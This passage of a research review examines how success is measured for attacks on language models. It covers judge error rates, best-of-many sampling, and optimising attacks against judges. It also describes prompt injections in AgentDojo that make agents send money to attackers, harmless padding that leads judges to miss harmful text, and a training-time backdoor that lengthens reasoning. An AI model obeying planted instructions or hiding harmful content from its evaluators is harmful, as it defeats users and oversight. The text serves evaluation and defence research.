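| 5% | 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% |

The judge is right 90% of the time in every row. It makes weak attacks look stronger and strong ones look weaker, and no defence, however good, could bring the reported rate below 10%. If the error rates are known, one can solve for the true rate:

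$$\alpha=\frac{r-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.05.$$

But $t$ and $f$ must be accurate for the responses being judged. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses as harmful, while such errors were rare on other models.

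Even a perfect judge of compliance would overstate harm if some of the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that some were innocuous, such as one for advice on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they thought complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

### New models and new styles

Recent studies report very different accuracies for judges. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate, at 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench reached 88.3% on the first set. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which gives a single overall verdict,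 was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged there were real successes. In that set, 73 of 330 responses were harmful, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. It tested four judges, including HarmBench's, on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. Average accuracy was below 60% on a sample split equally between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the responses. For unaltered requests, HarmBench's judge was 45% accurate on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict did not help much.

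How the researchers chose these responses explains much of the gap. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept many harmless responses that had misled StrongREJECT and might well mislead other judges. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, although its percentages give the opposite impression. The test measures how well judges separate real successes from convincing false ones, so its figures do not apply to the full set of responses in an ordinary evaluation. Mu's data are limited in a different way, because they come from older models, the newest of which is GPT-4o mini.

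In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. However, HarmBench's judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses (36%) when they were rewritten as stories, compared with 6 (12%) before. With so few responses, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Another judge, WildGuard, went from missing 2% to missing 12%. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges tested. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than one that gives the same content as a list.

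### One response, an average or the worst of many

Evaluators also have to decide how many responses to score for each input. Mazeika and colleagues score one, produced by greedy decoding, which takes little compute and is repeatable. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, 16.4% of greedy responses and 14.1% of randomly sampled ones were harmful, a difference that could be due to chance. Greedy responses can therefore be a fair guide to average behaviour across many requests, but they can be a poor guide for a single request, because an input that produces harmful text in 1% of random samples will usually have a harmless greedy response.

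Averaging the verdicts on many samples estimates the probability $p$ that a response is harmful, which the expected-reward objective aims to raise. Scoring the worst of $n$ responses instead measures the chance that at least one is harmful, which is $1-(1-p)^n$ for independent samples. If $p=0.01$, the same input typically scores 0% on its greedy response, about 1% on the average of many samples, and about 63% ($1-0.99^{100}$) on the worst of 100.

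A company that wants to know how often its users will see harmful text needs the average, while the worst of many samples matters to an attacker who wants one good answer, can ask repeatedly and can recognise success. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measures an attack's "success" by the highest score among the samples, and uses a separate measure, "strength", for how far the attack disables the safeguards. Worst-of-many results mean little unless the number of samples is stated, because any attack with a nonzero chance of success per sample will almost certainly succeed at least once given enough samples.

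Published comparisons have mixed these measures. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the search method of Zou and colleagues. The new method was allowed 392 responses to each request, while GCG was allowed one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. In a test on Llama 2 7B, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same requests, with a different judge. A worst-of-many result should therefore be compared with the result of simply repeating the unaltered requests.

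The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a model never produces harmful text but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, the chance of at least one reported success in 100 samples is also 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included the Best-of-N attack, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest.

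That correction is right for an attack that stops at its first flagged response. An attack that continues may collect several flagged responses to the same request, and only one has to be a real success. Beyer and colleagues had people check 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. They confirmed 59% of the greedy responses, and 54% of those that were the only flagged response among many samples. At the 54% rate, three flagged responses would include at least one real success about 90% of the time if the judge's errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were consistently wrong about some requests. Several flagged responses are still better evidence of success than one.

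### Optimising against the judge

An attack that uses a judge's score to guide its search is more likely than random sampling to find the judge's errors. The search moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, which may be harmful text or harmless text that the judge misclassifies. Suppose an attack examines 1,000 responses, none of them harmful, and the judge wrongly flags harmless text 1% of the time. The judge will flag about ten responses, and an attack that keeps the highest-scoring response will almost certainly return one of them. If the same judge decides the final result, the attack will appear to succeed almost every time. A different judge with the same error rate but independent errors would accept the returned response only 1% of the time.

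Mazeika and colleagues noted that some earlier attacks had used the same judge to guide the search and to score the results. They forbid optimising against HarmBench's main judge and supply a second one for use inside attacks. The second judge was built from a different model and half of the training data, and it agreed with people 88.6% of the time. But it repeated 26 of the main judge's 41 errors, so the two judges' errors are far from independent.

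*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem among its four judges. One judge was 59% accurate overall but only 30% accurate on responses that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy on those responses would also have been about 59%. Using a separate judge for the evaluation removes some of the false successes found by the search, but even a unanimous vote among several judges can be wrong.

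It is harder to tell how much real attacks gain from a judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as attacks progressed, and suggests that the search may be following noise in the judge. But people rated only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so an attack that turned many refusals into harmful answers would produce more flagged responses without necessarily changing their average rating. If the search were exploiting the judges' mistakes, we would also expect the judges' scores to rise consistently, and they did not.

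Beyer and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they used HarmBench's judge inside the expected-reward attack and StrongREJECT for the evaluation. With one response per request, the attack succeeded on 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed-target version succeeded on 32% or 37%, depending on the table in the paper. This gain is much smaller than the rise from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B reported by Geisler and colleagues, who used the same judge for the attack and the evaluation. Exploitation of the judge could explain part of the difference, but Beyer and colleagues also ran half as many steps and attacked a later version of the model.

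The model under test can also mislead the judge. Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to responses while leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate of their four judges on unaltered responses, then classified every harmful response as safe. Training a model to get low harmfulness scores from such a judge could therefore teach it to hide harmful content instead of refusing.

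### Whether flawed judges can still rank attacks

Many researchers only want to know which of two attacks is stronger, and an imperfect judge may be good enough for that. The formula for the reported rate can be rewritten as

$$r=f+(t-f)\,\alpha.$$

As long as the judge flags real successes more often than failures, $r$ rises with $\alpha$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every attack, ranking attacks by $r$ gives the correct order on average, although the differences in $r$ are smaller than those in $\alpha$. The rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 for HarmBench and StrongREJECT suggest that this ranking works in practice, at least for the 17 attacks tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

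Judges have also improved. Checking for refusal phrases matched human judgments about 70% of the time on HarmBench's data, while the best judge in Mu's comparison matched them more than 92% of the time on both of its datasets. The two best judges in that comparison both split the decision into parts, which suggests that better instructions can help even without a better model. Progress since 2024 looks more modest. JADES was four percentage points more accurate than HarmBench's judge on Mu's first dataset, which the designers of JADES had created.

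The argument about ranking depends on equal error rates. Without them, the ranking can be badly wrong, as Best-of-N's fall from first place to last shows. The assumption is most plausible for two versions of one attack on the same model, scored on the same number of responses. It is much less plausible for models that write in different styles, or when one attack gets a single try and another gets thousands. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. This requires human labels for some of the responses the judge rejected as well as some it flagged, because any successes it missed are among the rejected ones.

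## Goals that can be checked exactly

Some goals can be checked without a judge. If the attacker wants a chatbot to answer 42 to every sum, one line of code can test whether the attack worked, and everyone who checks the same outputs will count the same successes. Several groups have used goals of this kind in attacks on general-purpose models.

### Sums with a wrong answer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The models had to add, multiply or solve problems from the MATH collection, and the researchers varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The attacker controlled a marked part of each prompt, which the models were told to ignore. The attacker's goal was to make the model answer with the correct answer plus one, seven times the correct answer,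 or the number 42. For 31 + 26, the first two targets are 58 and 399.

For any fixed effort by the attacker, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. This held both when the attacker supplied many worked examples with wrong answers and when another model made up to 25 attempts, learning from each failure. When the goal was to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the success rate sometimes rose before it fell. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because a model that reasons very little is too weak to follow the attacker's pattern, so the attack fails.

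They also tried a gradient-based attack that changes the vectors the model reads in place of words. With an exact goal, the fixed-target loss is normally consistent, because the chance of success is just the probability of the target text. A reasoning model can reach the same answer by many routes, however. If $c$ is a chain of reasoning and $a$ the answer the attacker wants,

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(a\mid c,x).$$

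The attack sampled a chain from the model and raised the probability of that chain followed by $a$. This probability is one term of the sum, so it is a lower bound on the chance of success. More reasoning made this attack less successful on nearly all the tasks, but an attacker with enough unrestricted vectors succeeded almost every time.

By contrast, more reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues blame the unclear rules and the grader rather than the model. The attacking model could rewrite a request in any way, and it often removed the signs of bad intent. A general answer to the new version might break no rule, but the automatic grader compared it with the original request and could still score it as harmful. Human raters also often disagreed about such answers.

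That explanation is plausible, but arithmetic is an imperfect comparison, because the attacker controlled only part of the prompt in one case and all of it in the other. Their test of clear-cut rules is a better comparison, because the attacker had the same freedom as with harmful requests, and they report that more reasoning did help there.

Clear rules are not the whole explanation, though, because more reasoning also helped in some tests with vaguer goals. Human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview break a content policy at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. More reasoning also helped little in one test with an exact goal, the misclassification of altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that such images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

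McDonald and colleagues suspect that extra computation helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. They altered images by up to 16/255 to make three related models output a fixed sentence, with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the image. After 300 steps, the attacker's loss on the model with the most adversarial training was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. The instruction made almost no difference on the second model (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack on the least robust model succeeded despite it. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

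*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same split between clear and vague goals on 12 open models. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%, and the share of tests in which it protected a secret phrase from about 60% to about 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

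### Inspecting what an agent did

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and hopes the agent obeys them. The agent's actions leave traces that a program can check.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests injection attacks on agents in a simulated office, messaging service, travel agency and bank. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In the bank, for example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants it to send money to another account. A short program compares the state of the bank before and after the run to check whether the attacker's payment went through. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge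 too.

A second program checks whether the agent did what the user asked. Together, the two checks cover both a targeted and an untargeted goal.

| Bill paid correctly | Money sent to the attacker | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fails | Fails |
| No | No | Fails | Succeeds |
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A targeted attack that addressed the model and the user by name succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The best defence, which made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted data, reduced the success rate to 7.5%. Researchers still use AgentDojo, for example to test the defence in *StepGuard* (2026).

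A goal that can be checked exactly can still be badly chosen. In one example, the attacker wants the model to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the success rate was 0%. By this measure, an attack that leaks the user's information but doesn't book the hotel counts as a failure.

An attack's success rate can also be low because the model is unable to do what the attacker wants, as in the arithmetic tests. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack, and suggest that weaker ones often tried to obey the attacker and failed. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this shows whether the agent can do the task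 at all.

The checking programs can contain mistakes too. The US standards agency NIST fixed bugs in the tasks and removed some low-quality ones for its own version, *agentdojo inspect*. Exact rules and model judges can also give different totals for the same runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer test of prompt injection, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while exact rules counted 15.4%. Either total can be wrong, because a rule can miss a harmful action its author did not foresee and a judge can flag a harmless one.

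Newer tests also make the goal harder to define. According to *StepGuard*, the AgentDyn benchmark includes helpful instructions from third parties, so its designers had to decide which instructions an agent should follow before they could check whether it had made a mistake.

### How much correctness survives a jailbreak

Many forbidden requests ask for information, so an attack's success can't be checked by looking for changes in a simulated bank. Even experts may struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, so that the model's existing safety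 training made it refuse most of them. They then attacked the models and checked whether the answers were correct.

If $U_0$ is the model's accuracy without the refusal training or instructions, and $U$ its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack, the jailbreak tax is

$$\text{tax}=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0}.$$

The paper's text at one point defines a successful attack as one that produces a correct answer, which would make $U$ always 100%. The formulas show that any answer other than a refusal counts as a success.

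The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, the tax (the share of normal accuracy lost) was 91%, so only about 8% of the answers were right. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with example answers, barely reduced accuracy. Two rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the questions, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack on that model was 26%. Larger models did not have a lower tax.

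Part of the jailbreak tax may arise because the attack changes the question. If a rewritten problem is missing one of its numbers, the model may correctly solve a different problem. Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version of PAIR instructed not to change the question.

The tax also doesn't measure how often an attack works. Suppose one attack gets an answer 99% of the time and 8% of its answers are right, while another gets an answer 20% of the time and 90% are right. Out of 100 questions, the first yields about 8 correct answers and the second 18. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer should prefer the second, despite its lower success rate.

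Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and how much it reduced the accuracy of the model's answers. Souly and colleagues had earlier found that the attacks best at preventing refusals tended to make answers worse. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so both findings could be correct.

It is uncertain how well school mathematics represents the tasks that worry developers. To measure the tax on a real harmful task, an evaluator would need reliable answers and a version of the model without safety training. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to such versions and suggest cybersecurity as an area where results are easy to check.

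### Code that has to pass tests

Programs are another kind of free-form output with an exact test, because an evaluator can run them. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, ask how far the description of a programming task must change before the model's code goes wrong. They study ordinary variation in wording and assume no attacker, but their definition matches the minimum-distance problem for images. For a description $t$, a reworded description $x$ and a distance $d$,

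$$\Delta(t)=\min_x\{\,d(x,t)\ :\ \text{the code for } x \text{ fails}\,\}.$$

Since descriptions don't vary continuously, Paul and colleagues also measure the safe distance, the largest distance at which the model succeeds without failing on any closer description. If there are rewordings at distances of 1, 2 and 5, and the model fails only on the last, the failure distance is 5 and the safe distance is 2, with nothing in between to test. They found that models were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. The models they tested, including Codex and Llama 2, were several generations old by then.

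Formally, the code for $x$ fails if it behaves differently enough from the code for $t$. Correct code for $x$ therefore counts as a failure if the code for $t$ was faulty, unless the evaluator starts with tasks that the model gets right. The rewording must still ask for the same program. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so an attacker who wants a hidden security flaw could succeed with code that passes them all.

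### The reasoning or the final answer

A reasoning model's final answer can contradict its chain of reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models' correct answers eight times in a row without new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B again reasoned that the answer was C but then answered D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning was still right in about half the cases in which the model first changed to a wrong answer. With reasoning switched off, the written explanation was still right in only 13% to 15% of such cases.

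Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between explanation and answer, but most of the difference arises because reasoning mainly prevented cases in which both were wrong. On one set, those cases fell from about 26% of questions without reasoning to 6% with it, while cases with a right explanation and a wrong answer rose only from about 4% to 6%. In total, the model changed to a wrong answer on 30.1% of questions without reasoning and 12.0% with it.

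A multiple-choice answer is easy to check, but a judge is needed to determine what the reasoning concluded. In 100 cases where the answer didn't match the conclusion the first judge found, a second judge found the same conclusion as the first in 86 and no clear conclusion in 13. Mismatches were less common in arithmetic, where the answer is the last step of the reasoning.

Checking a model's reasoning instead of only its answer can reverse a result. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models more robust to planted instructions when only the answer counted. When they looked for the unwanted content in the reasoning instead, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Their explanation is that each extra token, like each extra sample in repeated sampling, is another chance to reveal something forbidden. If that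 chance is 0.01% per token, something forbidden appears about 1% of the time in 100 tokens and 80% of the time in 16,000. Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants and can see.

| Attacker's goal | What decides success |
|---|---|
| Mislead the user | The final answer |
| Steal a secret | Any text the attacker can read |
| Trigger a payment | Any use of the payment tool, even during the reasoning |
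| Raise running costs | The length of the reasoning |

The last goal may require a correct answer. *BadThink* (2025) describes an attack that tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger makes the model reason for longer without changing its answer. On competition mathematics, the reasoning became about five times as long.

### Whether researchers should prefer formal problems

In a 2025 paper published at ICML in 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking language models is making no measurable progress, partly because goals such as "harmful output" are vague. To advance scientific understanding, they want researchers to work on smaller, formally defined problems. They argue that if the field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

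Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar view. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another proposal is to train a model to reveal a key only in response to one particular input. The researcher then knows that a successful input exists, so a failed attack means the search missed it. With an ordinary chat model, a failed attack could also mean that the model is robust.

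Even a simple goal needs a precise definition. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), attackers tried to teach a model that 2 + 2 = 5. The paper counts only an answer of 5 as success, but notes that more answers would count if the attacker's goal were any wrong answer.

The test of an attack's success can be exact even when the attacker's inputs have no limits. AgentDojo, for example, lets the attacker write anything and still checks the outcome with a program. This weakens one reply to Rando and colleagues, which is that the field has become messier because it now studies real security, where attackers have no limits. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. They say progress is still hard to measure because the search for attacks is difficult and realistic environments take a lot of resources to build, so an exact goal removes only one of several obstacles.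 Attacks on image classifiers have had exact goals and limits for over a decade, and the classifiers are still easy to fool. Exact goals did let researchers find out that defences had failed, as Tramèr and colleagues did with thirteen of them.

Schwinn and colleagues raise a more serious objection to their own proposal, which is that success on simple problems may not carry over to real ones. They point out that people have bypassed the safeguards of leading models with simple rephrasings that automatic attacks had not revealed. The results of Zaremba and colleagues support this concern. Someone who had tested only arithmetic would have wrongly concluded that longer reasoning nearly solves the problem for harmful requests too.

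Others argue that forbidding a chatbot to produce certain outputs is a simpler demand than requiring an image classifier to always be right. This is true if a program can recognise the forbidden outputs, but a program can miss even a leaked secret phrase. Wu and colleagues counted a leak only if the exact phrase appeared, so a model that spelled it backwards would have passed. Instructions for making explosives are harder to recognise because they can be worded in countless ways. Rando and colleagues add that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions whose answers are forbidden only in combination.

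"Never produce this" is also incomplete as a goal, because a model that refuses every request meets it. Evaluators therefore have to check that the model still does its job, which brings back much of the difficulty of checking "always be right." AgentDojo's second program makes this check for a limited set of tasks, but nobody can write such a program for everything people ask a chatbot to do.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Rando and colleagues accept that attacks with vague goals are worth demonstrating when the harm is clear and immediate. They ask only that researchers state whether their work is for security or for scientific understanding. Schwinn and colleagues also describe simple objectives as a complement to realistic tests. Exact goals are better for comparing two attacks or defences, but a developer who claims that a chatbot is safe to release also has to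 test it on the vaguer harms that people care about.
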